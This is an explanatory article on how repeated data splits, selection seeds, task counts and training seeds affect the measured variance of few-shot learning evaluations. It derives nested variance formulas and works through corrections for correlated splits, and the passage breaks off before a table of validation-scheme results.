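# Repeated runs in few-shot learning evaluation: how data splits, selection seeds and task counts shape measured differences between methods

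## How a few-shot method is scored, and where chance enters

Few-shot learning adapts a machine-learning model to a new problem using a handful of labelled examples, usually fewer than twenty per class. It is used when annotation is expensive or privacy rules keep data scarce. One form, in-context learning, puts the examples in a language model's prompt and changes no parameters. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on the few examples, while meta-learning trains a model beforehand on thousands of small problems so that it adapts quickly to a new one.

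A model trained on so few examples depends heavily on which ones it receives. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, fine-tuned DINOv2-small, a pretrained image model, on EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs. With one labelled image per class, the 95% interval for a single test ran from below 50% accuracy to above 80%. They note that earlier comparisons often averaged about three such tests and gave no error bars, so changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of two methods. The usual remedy is to repeat the test and average the results, but several parts of a few-shot evaluation can be repeated, and repeating each one averages out a different source of chance.

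### One evaluation from start to finish

Few-shot methods are evaluated on tasks, which some authors call episodes. Each task is a small classification problem with its own classes and examples. The method learns from the task's support set, which has a few labelled examples per class, and the evaluator scores it on the query set, which has other examples of the same classes. An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K support examples per class, so a 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support examples.

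Pecher, Srba and colleagues used such tasks in *Automatic Combination of Sample Selection Strategies for Few-Shot Learning* (first posted in 2024) to compare 23 selection strategies, which are rules for choosing the labelled examples in the support set. The current version (2026) appeared in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics and covers models as recent as Gemma-3, from 2025. One of the datasets, HWU-64, contains requests to a voice assistant, sorted by what the speaker wants.

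To score one strategy on a dataset like this, the evaluator first makes a data split, which divides the dataset into training, validation and test parts. The split also determines which examples count as labelled, up to 200 per class. The strategy then picks five of these labelled examples per class, either at random or by ranking them on some property, such as how hard each one was for a model to learn.

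Next, the evaluator builds a task by drawing five classes, such as "set alarm", "play music", "currency", "joke" and "taxi", and 16 test sentences, or queries, for each. For in-context learning, the prompt lists the five class names as options, gives the support sentences with their labels, and ends with one unlabelled query. The model may generate at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and an answer that names several classes counts as wrong. Accuracy on the task is the share of the 5 × 16 = 80 queries answered correctly, so each query is worth 1.25 percentage points. The evaluator then draws another five classes and their queries, repeats the scoring for some hundreds of tasks, and reports the mean accuracy.

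Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled It Again*, present the most common version of this routine as an algorithm with no separate selection step. For every task, it shuffles the classes and takes N of them, shuffles the examples of each class, and assigns the first K to the support set and the next few to the query set. Pecher and colleagues use this as a baseline called "classic selection". Their other baseline, "random selection", draws five examples per class once and keeps them for every task. This is closer to the situation of someone who can label only 25 examples and has to keep using them. Chance then enters through a single draw of examples rather than a new draw for each task, which affects how quickly averaging removes it.

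### Where chance enters

*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024) reviews 415 papers and catalogues the sources of randomness they address. Most of these sources correspond to a step in the procedure above.

The data split comes first because it determines both what a method can learn from and what it is tested on. An accident in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) shows how much the split can affect scores. The experimenters ran a learned planning model with three random seeds, each meant to hold out different test problems, but the problem lists were so short that two seeds held out the same ones. The score differed by 1.5 points between those two runs, which only randomness in training can explain, and by 11.0 points when compared with the third run, which held out other problems.

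Within a split, the selection seed fixes the random choices in one run of a selection strategy. Even strategies that rank examples often involve such choices. Several in the selection study pick the first example of each class at random and build on it. The choice of examples can greatly affect performance. The survey by Pecher and colleagues cites work on meta-learning in which the best and worst support sets differed in performance by up to 90%.

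The order of the examples is a separate source of variation. In some in-context experiments, reordering the same examples reduced a model's accuracy from state-of-the-art to the level of random guessing. Order and choice also interact, because changing the examples also changes their order.

The random starting values of a model's parameters, called the initialisation, are a further source of chance for methods that train, but not for in-context learning. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) separates this source from randomness at test time. Its method trains a soft prompt, a set of adjustable vectors that steers an otherwise unchanged model. When the prompt was retrained from three seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was 12 to 43% of their mean, depending on the dataset. When it was trained once and only the test was repeated with new seeds, the standard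 deviation was at most 5% of the mean.

Last, each task has its own classes and queries. Telling "volume up" from "volume down" is harder than telling "joke" from "taxi", so some draws of five classes are easier than others. The queries add noise even when the classes are equally hard. If a classifier answers 80% of all possible queries correctly, its measured accuracy will have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points across draws of 80 independent queries.

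Repeated runs show only the variation that comes from what the evaluator redraws for each run. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, reports three runs of one model with different seeds, where standard deviations were below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured. The paper takes this as evidence that the runs are reproducible, but warns against using these deviations to judge whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same test items and the choice of items is the larger source of uncertainty.

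### Splits, selection runs and tasks

The selection study by Pecher and colleagues repeats the evaluation at three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator draws afresh | Repeats | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data split | Training, validation and test parts; the labelled pool | 5 | 5 |
| Selection run | Support examples, and whatever else the seed controls | 10 per split | 50 |
| Task | Five classes and 16 queries for each | 600 per run (300 for in-context learning) | 30,000 (15,000) |

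The count is lower for in-context learning because large language models are expensive to run. Even so, 15,000 tasks with 80 queries each come to 1.2 million answers for each combination of strategy, model and dataset. Pecher and colleagues say they use so much repetition to reduce unwanted randomness, and they concede that it may also obscure some of the benefit of selection.

These levels are nested. Seed 3 on the first split is unrelated to seed 3 on the second, since the strategy is choosing from two different pools. The selection level also includes variation from initialisation and example order, which have no level of their own. Pecher and colleagues vary the seed partly to expose a strategy to these changes. They train the underlying meta-learning and fine-tuning models three times and keep the one that does best on validation data, whereas the rest of the design takes an average.

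### The variance of the average

A simple model of the score makes the effect of each kind of repeat exact. Take task t, in selection run s, on split r, and write its accuracy as

score(r, s, t) = μ + a(r) + b(r, s) + c(r, s, t)

Here μ is the overall mean, which the evaluator wants to know. The split effect a(r) is the amount by which split r raises or lowers every score on it. The selection effect b(r, s) does the same for one support set, and the task effect c(r, s, t) is whatever remains for the single task. Each effect averages zero over all possible draws, and the effects are assumed to be independent. Their variances, V_split, V_selection and V_task, are called the variance components.

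Now average over R splits, S selection runs per split and T tasks per run. The mean μ stays as it is. The average contains R split effects, each with weight 1/R. Multiplying a quantity by 1/R multiplies its variance by 1/R², and the variances of independent quantities add, so the split effects contribute R × V_split/R² = V_split/R. There are RS selection effects with weight 1/(RS), and they contribute V_selection/(RS) by the same reasoning. The RST task effects contribute V_task/(RST). Altogether:

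variance of the average = V_split/R + V_selection/(RS) + V_task/(RST)

Biologists have long used this formula for multi-stage laboratory work. Wernisch (2002), in *Can Replication Save Noisy Microarray Data?*, derived it for gene-activity measurements in which an experimenter grows several cultures, prepares several arrays from each, and scans each array several times. Measurements from one culture share that culture's peculiarities, so their errors are correlated, and Wernisch concluded that adding cultures is the best way to reduce the variance if cost is not a constraint. Die, Roman and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Sampling Plan Optimization for RT-qPCR Experiments in Plants*, applied the same three terms to blueberry tissue. They note that plant scientists commonly took one sample, processed it once and repeated only the final measurement, where repetition turned out to help least.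 A few-shot evaluation with one split, one support set and 600 tasks also repeats only the last stage.

T appears only in the last term. All the tasks in a selection run use the same support set, so if that set is a lucky one, every task score is a little too high by the same amount, even after a thousand more tasks. Adding tasks therefore gives a more precise estimate of the accuracy of this particular support set on this particular split. Checking whether the support set or the split was lucky requires drawing a new one. R divides all three terms because each new split brings new selection runs and new tasks.

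In an invented but plausible example, the split effect has a standard deviation of 1 point, the selection effect 2 points and the task effect 10 points, so the variance components are 1, 4 and 100. Under the 5 × 10 × 600 design, the three terms are 1/5 = 0.2, 4/50 = 0.08 and 100/30,000 = 0.003. The task effect varies by far the most, but it contributes only about 1% of the variance of the average. Doubling the tasks to 1,200 per run lowers the total from 0.283 to 0.282, while doubling the splits lowers it to 0.142.

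The formula depends on what the evaluator redraws. Under classic selection, every task has its own support set, so variation from that draw is part of the task effect and averages out over all 30,000 tasks. A strategy that keeps one set per run has only 50 draws to average over. Reusing tasks also changes the divisor. Luo and colleagues keep one seed throughout so that every method is tested on the same 600 tasks per dataset. If an evaluator did this across the selection runs within a split, all the runs would share the same classes and queries, and the variance from those classes and queries would be divided by RT instead of RST. Tasks drawn from a small test set also share examples, which determines whether an error bar applies only to that dataset or also to new data.

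### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard error of the average is the square root of its variance. It is the standard deviation that the average would show if someone repeated the whole evaluation many times. The standard deviation of single runs measures how far one run typically lands from the mean. Adding independent runs reduces the standard error of the average, but it only improves the estimate of the standard deviation of single runs and does not make that deviation smaller.

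With the invented numbers, a single run of 600 tasks has a variance of 1 + 4 + 100/600 = 5.17 and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The average over all 50 runs has a variance of 0.283 and a standard error of 0.53 points. The standard deviation is the relevant measure for someone who will label 25 examples once and deploy the result, while the standard error is relevant to claims about a strategy's average accuracy.

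The 50 runs come in five groups of ten that share a split, so they are not all independent. The common shortcut of dividing the standard deviation of single runs by the square root of their number therefore gives a result that is about 40% too small here, 2.3/√50 = 0.32.

Published tables need similar care, since "standard deviation" may refer to the spread of numbers that are already averages. Pecher and colleagues average each selection run over the five splits before they compute the spread across the ten runs. In the invented example, that procedure would give about 0.9 points, although the selection effect on any one split has a standard deviation of 2 points. They also report that the deviation due to splits and sampled tasks is up to 0.1 points on average, and explain that it is small because they calculated it over many repeats. That explanation fits the error of an average, which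 shrinks with more repeats, but not the spread from one split to the next, which would stay the same however many splits they used.

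## Measuring how much each source of chance contributes

To use the three-term variance formula, an evaluator needs estimates of the variance components, which differ between models and between datasets. The evaluator can get these from a pilot study, a smaller set of runs made before deciding how many splits, selection runs and tasks to use. In the pilot, the evaluator deliberately varies the sources of chance and records how much the score changes.

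The sources of chance are hard to measure separately because they interact. Reordering the examples in a prompt may change accuracy a lot for one set of examples and hardly at all for another, so a measurement on a single set can mislead. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) designed a pilot method to deal with this in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*. They applied it to in-context learning and fine-tuning on seven text-classification datasets, and to meta-learning on three of them. They examined the data split, the order of the examples, the initialisation, label selection and example choice. Label selection draws the 1,000 training examples that count as labelled, and example choice draws the few of those that go into the prompt.

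### Three ways to probe a source

The easiest way to repeat an evaluation is to change the overall random seed on every run and let everything vary. This gives a fair estimate of the total spread, but it doesn't show how much of that spread comes from example order.

A second way is to keep one arbitrary split, labelled pool and set of examples, and shuffle only the order of the examples. Any change in the score is then due to order, but the result holds only for that set of examples. A third way is to repeat this with many splits, pools and sets of examples and average the results.

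Pecher and colleagues compared all three on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. In a separate set of runs where everything varied, the overall standard deviation of the F1 score was 2.244 points for Flan-T5 and 1.043 points for Zephyr-7B.

| Source | Flan-T5, all vary | Flan-T5, others fixed once | Flan-T5, averaged over settings | Zephyr, all vary | Zephyr, others fixed once | Zephyr, averaged over settings |
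|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label selection | 2.517 | 2.594 | 2.167 | 1.122 | 1.004 | 0.863 |
| Data split | 2.362 | 2.480 | 2.128 | 1.185 | 0.402 | 0.664 |
| Example choice | 2.370 | 3.191 | 2.123 | 1.052 | 0.406 | 0.744 |
| Example order | 2.131 | 3.014 | 0.869 | 1.138 | 0.957 | 0.456 |

(The paper's own comparison table has the averaged Flan-T5 figures for label selection and data split the other way round. The ones here follow its detailed results.)

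If the evaluator lets everything vary, all four sources look about equally strong, because the evaluator has run the same experiment four times. Fixing the other sources at a single arbitrary setting can overestimate or underestimate a source's effect. For Flan-T5, it gives example order a deviation of 3.014, more than all the sources produce together. Order evidently mattered unusually much in that setting, since the average over many settings is 0.869. For Zephyr, a single setting underestimates the effects of the data split and example choice, giving deviations of about 0.4 when the averages are 0.66 and 0.74. Under Pecher and colleagues' rule for these two simpler methods, a source matters if its deviation is at least half the overall deviation, so an evaluator relying on that single setting would have dismissed both the split and example choice.

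### The averaging method, step by step

To measure one source of chance, the evaluator draws a setting for all the others and holds it fixed while scoring the model under N different states of that source, such as N orders of the same examples. These are the investigation runs, and the evaluator computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores. The evaluator then repeats the process with new settings for the other sources, using M settings in all. Pecher and colleagues call these repeats mitigation runs. The scores form a grid with M rows and N columns.

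The contributed standard deviation is the average of the M row deviations, and it measures the source under study. The mitigated standard deviation is the standard deviation of the M row means, and it measures everything else. For the overall standard deviation, which the paper calls that of the "golden model", the evaluator makes a separate set of L = N × M runs and redraws every source each time. The importance score is then

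importance = (contributed − mitigated) / overall

Here is an invented grid for example order, with N = 3 and M = 3. Real pilots need more runs.

| Setting of the other sources | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Row mean | Row standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 72 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| Second | 79 | 80 | 81 | 80 | 1 |
| Third | 73 | 76 | 79 | 76 | 3 |

The contributed deviation is (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2. The mitigated deviation is the standard deviation of the row means 72, 80 and 76, which is 4. If nine separate runs give an overall deviation of 4.5, the importance of order is (2 − 4)/4.5 = −0.44. An evaluator who had fixed the other sources once would have reported a deviation of 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on the row.

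A score above zero means that the source contributes more than all the others combined, and Pecher and colleagues count only such sources as important. This threshold is demanding, since a source with a negative score can still change results by several points.

They set N to 10 throughout, and M to 20 for in-context learning or 100 for fine-tuning and meta-learning, where the models are smaller and need less compute. That makes 200 runs per source for in-context learning and 1,000 for the other two. With four sources and the overall runs, one in-context model on one dataset takes 1,000 evaluations. In a new setting, they suggest adding runs until the results change by less than a chosen tolerance, and keeping M at least as large as N.

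In Pecher and colleagues' own check, with Flan-T5 on SST2, the contributed deviation settled after six to eight investigation runs, and raising M from 100 to 500 changed little. The size of the test set had more effect. Label selection scored 0.56 with the full test set and 0.37 with 1,000 test examples. When they also cut M to 10, it fell to 0.16, and with 500 test examples it reached zero. Its contributed deviation stayed near 2.2, while the mitigated deviation rose from 0.90 to 2.19, probably because each row of the grid then has its own small test set, and an easy or hard one shifts the whole row. When they studied the split itself, the test set changed within rows, and the contributed deviation rose instead, from 2.13 to 2.67. The Flan-T5 figures in the comparison above match the run on the full test set, but the larger models had only 1,000 test examples, and Pecher and colleagues accept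 that this may have affected those models' scores.

### Results for the models of 2024

The in-context models were Flan-T5 base, LLaMA-2-13B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, which were ordinary research models in 2024 but are small and old now. The choice of examples was the most important source of chance for these models, with an average score of 0.25 across models and datasets. Flan-T5 was an exception on datasets with more than two classes, where its average score was −0.39.

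For the fine-tuned models, BERT and RoBERTa, the data split averaged 0.52 and label selection 0.34, the highest averages of any source. Results for in-context learning were less uniform. The split counted as important in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and label selection in 16.

The effect of example order depended on the number of classes. In-context learning had an average order score of −0.28 on two-class datasets and 0.16 on the others. In fine-tuning, where order means the sequence in which the model sees its training data, the average fell from 0.25 on two-class datasets to −0.14 on the others. An evaluator therefore cannot use a pilot on a two-class sentiment dataset to judge how much order matters on a dataset with fourteen topics.

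More examples in the prompt reduced the importance of example choice for every model and dataset tested. For Zephyr on SST2, the importance score fell from 0.39 with two examples per class to 0.02 with ten. The score is relative, so 0.02 means that example choice still contributed about as much as all the other sources together. The number of examples had no consistent effect on the importance of example order.

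### The dispute over example order

Early in-context learning experiments found large effects of example order, but these disappeared in later studies when researchers chose the examples carefully. Pecher and colleagues argue that the effects earlier researchers attributed to order were partly due to the choice of examples, and that models are not consistently sensitive to order even when the examples are chosen at random.

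Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. For each dataset, they drew 10 sets of examples and tried each set in 10 orders, scoring every combination on 500 test questions. To make orders comparable across sets, they sorted each set by label and alphabetically, then applied the same ten shuffles to all of them. The average deviation was 1.97 points across orders with the examples fixed, and 2.25 points, only 14% more, across sets of examples with the order fixed. Both are contributed deviations, as in the previous method, and both can be calculated from a single grid of 100 runs.

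Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. Li and colleagues compare order with example choice alone, while the importance score in the 2024 study compares order with all other sources of chance together. The raw deviations in the 2024 results are closer to Li and colleagues' findings than the importance scores are. On SNIPS, a dataset with seven classes of user request, the deviation contributed by example choice was 0.9 to 1.1 times that contributed by order in all four models. On SST2, which has two classes, the ratio was 1.4 to 3.0. All the classification datasets that Li and colleagues used have at least four classes, so their finding fits the 2024 multi-class results but does not test the two-class results. The studies still partly disagree on AG News, a four-class dataset that both used, where the ratio was 1.01 for Li and colleagues and 1.1 to 2.0 in the 2024 study.

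Prompt wording also matters. Most of the 2024 results come from a prompt that states the task and lists the possible answers. When Pecher and colleagues switched to minimal prompts, such as the sentence followed by "Sentiment?", order became important in many cases where it had not mattered before, most of all for Flan-T5. The larger models changed less.

Results from newer models are mixed on whether the choice of examples or their order matters more. Li and colleagues found that choice outweighed order by 67% in Gemma-3-27B, while order outweighed choice in GPT-5-nano. The deviation from choice was 46% larger than that from order on generation tasks such as mathematics problems, and 9% larger on classification tasks. It therefore seems sensible to measure the effect of order separately in a pilot, at least when the task has more than two classes. Fixing one order for all runs may leave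 out a source of variation about as large as the choice of examples.

### Training seeds and generation seeds

For methods that train on the few examples, the spread in scores comes partly from training and partly from randomness when the finished model generates its answers. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, the soft-prompt study from September 2026, found that retraining changed the scores far more than repeating the test with new generation seeds. The deviation across training runs averaged 28% of the mean score over eight object-detection datasets in a 10-shot setting, and on one of them the three retrained prompts scored 16.6, 17.0 and 7.0. Repeating only the generation step would have produced a narrow error bar around a score that retraining could cut by more than half.

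The results for one dataset in that comparison need caution, because the prompt trained with the first seed scored 28.8 in the retraining experiment but only 12 to 13 when retested with new generation seeds. A difference in settings probably explains a gap this large, and averaging over seeds would not reveal that difference.

The paper attributes the training spread to different initialisations, but it also says that every soft prompt started from the same point, the model's internal representation of a space character. If that was so in these runs, the seed must have affected something else, perhaps the order of the training images. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports the reverse. Its seed set the initialisation but was never passed to the code that shuffles the data, so all three runs in each group saw the training examples in the same order, and the published deviations don't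 include the effect of data order. Logging the split, the examples, their order and the starting parameters for two different seeds before running a pilot would show which of them actually differ.

The size of the training effect also depends on the method. The soft-prompt experiments included LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. Retrained from the same seeds, LoRA varied less than the soft prompt on six of the eight datasets. The soft prompt's deviation was reportedly 7.9 times LoRA's on average, but one dataset with a ratio of 36.9 raises the average, and the median ratio is 3.6. A pilot on one method therefore does not give the variance components of the method it is compared with.

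Outside few-shot learning, randomness in training also tends to matter more than randomness in generation. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of an image generator and drew 10 sets of images from each. A standard quality score varied 3.2 times as much between copies as between sets from the same copy. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) gives a general ordering: randomness in scoring affects a comparison no more than randomness in generation, which affects it no more than randomness in training. The ordering depends on assumptions about nesting and independence, and it failed in a case the paper reports where independence did not hold. In-context learning has no training step, so the pilot runs should vary the examples and the split instead.

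### From a pilot to variance components

The importance score is useful for ranking sources, but its values cannot go into the variance formula because it subtracts standard deviations. Variances of independent sources add, so standard deviations of 3 and 4 points combine to 5 points, not 7. Squaring the standard deviations for the order of examples in Flan-T5 gives a contributed variance of 0.869² = 0.76 and a mitigated variance of 1.928² = 3.72, so order accounts for about 17% of the total.

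The same calculation gives 85% for label selection, 90% for the split and 86% for example choice. With order included, the shares total 278%, whereas they would total 100% if the sources simply added up. The excess probably arises because label selection, the split and example choice all end up replacing the four examples in the prompt. A new split changes the labelled pool, a new pool changes which sentences are available, and a new choice picks different sentences. Averaging over settings keeps a source's share from depending on one arbitrary setting of the others, but it does not remove the variance that the source shares with them. Dufour and colleagues found a smaller excess when they varied initialisation, data order and training noise one at a time. The three deviations combined to 0.50, while varying everything together gave 0.44.

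A nested pilot avoids the double counting, because it follows the same levels as the final evaluation. The evaluator draws R splits, makes S selection runs on each, and scores T tasks per run. The variance components then follow from the bottom up:

V_task = average variance of the task scores within a run

V_selection = average variance of the run means within a split − V_task/T

V_split = variance of the split means − (average variance of the run means within a split)/S

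The subtractions are necessary because every mean includes some noise from the level below. Suppose the true variance components are 1 for the split, 4 for selection and 100 for tasks, and a pilot has 4 selection runs per split and 100 tasks per run. Run means within a split then have an expected variance of 4 + 100/100 = 5, and split means have an expected variance of 1 + 5/4 = 2.25. This is more than double the true split component, and subtracting 5/4 recovers the correct value of 1. In a real pilot, the result can be negative, which means that the effect is too small for the pilot to detect, and the usual practice is to enter zero.

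*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a similar layout to judge benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for analysing the inside of neural networks. It compares the variance between four versions of the tool with the variance between training seeds and between snapshots of one training run. On two of its measures, the versions accounted for only about a tenth of the variance. This share may be an overestimate because the paper's formulas leave out the subtractions.

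The remaining problem is precision. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a language model to reason in Greek three times and changed only the seed. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 95% interval for that deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The same calculation, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, gives these limits for other pilots:

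| Independent runs | Lower limit, as a multiple of the measured deviation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so with five splits the true variance of the split means could be more than eight times the measured one. The split component is the hardest to estimate because it has the fewest independent draws and the pilot must also subtract noise from it. The Greek scores suggest another difficulty. Two runs agree closely and one is far below them, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret as an occasional training failure. A pilot of three or five runs can easily miss such a failure and give a standard deviation that is much too small.

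## Repeating the data split

A new data split changes the labelled pool, the validation examples used to tune a method's settings, and the test set. In benchmarks that split by class, it also changes which classes the method has to tell apart.

A single split can rank the weaker method first, because a split can affect two methods differently. Suppose method A is better than method B by 1 point on average, but the difference varies between splits with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the differences are normally distributed, B comes out ahead on 31% of splits. Averaging over five independent splits lowers that chance to 13%.

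Results also vary between data splits outside few-shot learning. In *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images* (2026), a deep-learning benchmark for quality control, the balanced accuracy of the top-ranked method ranged from 83.8% to 88.9% over five splits. No method was best on all five, and the leading methods' scores varied between splits by about as much as their averages differed. The methods tended to do well or badly on the same splits, largely because of which acquisition units the healthy test samples came from, according to the paper.

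### How much resampling the data matters

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) made the standard measurement of this effect in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They studied five cases: image classification, image segmentation, two language tasks with the model BERT, and predicting how strongly short protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness, they trained with 200 different seeds while holding the other sources at their initial values.

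Bouthillier and colleagues varied the data with the bootstrap, which draws a training set from the full dataset with replacement, so that some examples appear more than once, and tests on examples that were never drawn. This resampling was the largest source of variance. The variance from initialisation was generally less than half as large, and similar to the variance from the order of the training data. They also repeated the search for good hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. On average, this added about as much variance as initialisation did.

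Estimating the effect of one source of variation while holding the others at a single setting can give the wrong answer, but the result for the data split agrees with what Pecher and colleagues found for fine-tuned few-shot models.

In the three classification cases, the spread from resampling was close to what the limited number of test examples would produce alone, using the same calculation as for a task's 80 queries. Small test sets therefore probably caused much of the split effect in these experiments. In few-shot learning the training set is also tiny, so the choice of labelled examples should account for more of the split effect.

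### Averaging runs that share something

Many evaluations change only the initialisation between runs and keep the same split and tuned settings. Scores from such runs are correlated, because whatever stays fixed raises or lowers all of them together. Let V be the variance of a single run's score if the evaluator redrew everything, including what stayed fixed, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of the runs.

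The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For k runs, there are k variances of size V and k(k − 1) covariances of size ρV. Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides its variance by k²:

variance of the average = [kV + k(k − 1)ρV]/k² = V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV

With V = 1 and ρ = 0.3, five runs give a variance of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and fifty runs give 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3 = 0.314. Adding more runs never brings the variance below 0.3.

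The three-term formula for nested designs has the same limit. Selection runs on one split share the split effect, so ρV equals V_split. In the earlier invented example, where V_split is 1 and a single run has a variance of 5.17, ρ is 1/5.17, or about 0.19.

Randomising more sources lowers ρ, because it turns a shared error into separate errors that partly cancel. Suppose the shared 0.3 consists of 0.2 from the split and 0.1 from tuning. If every run now gets its own split, V is still 1 but ρ falls to 0.1, and the variance of the mean of fifty runs drops from 0.314 to 0.118 without any extra runs. The scores in the results table spread out more, however, because the variance between runs, V(1 − ρ), rises from 0.7 to 0.9. A small standard deviation across seeds may therefore mean only that the evaluator fixed the most important sources of variation.

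The most thorough procedure also repeats the hyperparameter search on every split. If each search takes T training runs, k splits need about k × T runs, whereas tuning once and reusing the settings needs about k + T. With 100 splits and 100 trials per search, that is 10,000 runs versus 200. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, repeating the search on each of 100 splits took 1,070 hours, about 51 times as long as the 21 hours needed for tuning once and reusing the settings.

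How much precision the faster procedure loses depends on what else it randomises. With only new initialisations, the usual practice, even 100 runs were at best about as precise as two fully re-tuned ones. With new data splits, 100 runs were as precise as two to ten fully re-tuned runs, depending on the case, and with everything randomised except the hyperparameter search, as precise as two to 100. In the best case, the faster procedure therefore cut computing time 51-fold with almost no loss of precision. In the worst case, it saved almost no time for the same precision, since two fully re-tuned runs would also have taken about 21 hours.

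### Why splits of one dataset are not independent

Repeated splits reuse the same examples. If an evaluator splits 1,000 examples 80/20 at random, two splits share about 640 of their 800 training examples and 40 of their 200 test examples. The other 160 or so test examples from the first split are training examples in the second. If the dataset contains too many easy examples, scores will tend to be too high on every split.

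This matters for claims about new data of the same kind, which most papers are meant to support. For these claims, scores from different splits are correlated, and the split term V_split/R in the nested formula is too small because it assumes that each split comes with fresh data. It doesn't matter if the claim is only about the method's average over all possible splits of this dataset. Random splits count as independent draws for estimating that average, and using more of them brings the estimate closer to it.

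Nadeau and Bengio proposed the usual correction in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. Let S² be the sample variance of the scores from J random splits, each with n₁ training and n₂ test examples. The correlation can't be estimated from S², which on average equals V(1 − ρ). By the formula for correlated runs, the true variance of the average score is V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]. Dividing this variance by V(1 − ρ) shows that S² needs to be multiplied by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ), whereas the uncorrected calculation uses only 1/J.

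The correlation ρ is unknown and hard to estimate, so Nadeau and Bengio replace it with n₂/(n₁ + n₂), the share of the data in the test set. This would be exact if the loss on a test example depended only on that example and the size of the training set, and not on which examples were in it. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) becomes n₂/n₁, and

corrected variance of the average = (1/J + n₂/n₁) × S²

For example, suppose the scores from 80/20 splits have a standard deviation of 3 points. The ratio n₂/n₁ is 0.25, and the standard errors are:

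| Splits | Uncorrected standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.77 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.53 |

Without the correction, an evaluator could make the error bar as small as they liked by repeatedly re-splitting the same data, whereas the corrected error bar levels off at 1.5 points. Nadeau and Bengio checked the method on 500 samples of 300 examples each from a letter-recognition dataset. The uncorrected test rejected true hypotheses far more often than its nominal 10% rate, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%.

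Confidence intervals can still miss the true value too often after the Nadeau–Bengio correction. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) examined 95% confidence intervals from cross-validation, which divides a dataset into equal parts and tests on each in turn. Over 1,833 datasets, the intervals contained the true value only about 55% of the time without the correction and about 76% of the time with it.

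The approximation can also make the standard error too large, and few-shot learning is an extreme case. With 25 training and 975 test examples, n₂/n₁ is 39, and the corrected standard error for ten splits is about 20 times the uncorrected one, which is far too large. The score varies mostly with the choice of the 25 training examples, which hardly overlap between splits, and the approximation leaves this variation out. The correction makes sense when most of the data goes into training. For tiny training sets, a rough alternative is to estimate the squared standard error as S²/J plus the sampling variance of the test set, which is p(1 − p)/n₂ for an accuracy of p. With a standard deviation of 3 points over ten splits and 80% accuracy, the standard error is then about 1.6 points.

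### How soon more splits stop helping

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that additional splits keep improving precision for longer than the approximation by Nadeau and Bengio predicts. Under that approximation, with 20% of the data in the test set, five splits would bring the variance within a factor of two of its lower limit, so there would be little reason to make many more. They measured how many times larger a single test set would have to be to match the precision of several splits. At 20 splits, the approximation implies a factor of 4.2, but the factor reached about 11 in their experiments on tissue images and language-model fine-tuning.

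The benefit depended on the method. In simulations with 200 splits, the factor was about 5 for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and 15 for random features, a more flexible one. This is probably because retraining a method that is sensitive to its training data changes its mistakes on the same test examples, so there is more error to average out. Few-shot methods are usually sensitive to their training data, although Eve and colleagues did not test tiny support sets. Their measure leaves out variation in the trained models' true performance, so it can't be used to predict the total standard error.

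### Splitting a few labelled examples for validation

Few-shot methods that train also need validation data, and every example used for validation is one fewer for training. Some earlier work avoided this by using fixed hyperparameters. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) showed in *FewNLU* why that is risky. They tested PET, a method that rewrites a classification problem as a sentence with a missing word, on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. With the fixed settings from earlier work, accuracy ranged from 61.1% to 80.3% depending on the wording of the prompt, and researchers can't tell which wording is best without validation data.

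They compared several ways to divide the labelled examples. Each makes K divisions, trains every candidate setting on all of them, and keeps the setting with the best average validation score. With 64 labelled examples and K = 4, the three main schemes work as follows:

- Multi-Splits divides the examples at random in a fixed ratio and repeats this K times. With a 1:1 ratio, every run has 32 training and 32 validation examples.
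- Cross-validation makes K equal parts and validates on each in turn, so every run has 48 training and 16 validation examples.
- Minimum description length always trains on one half of the examples and cuts the other half into K parts. It validates on one part at a time and adds the earlier parts to the training data, so the training set grows from 32 to 56 examples while each validation set has only eight.

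They judged each scheme by the test score of the settings it chose, and by the rank correlation between validation and test scores across all candidate settings. These are the averages over seven language tasks:

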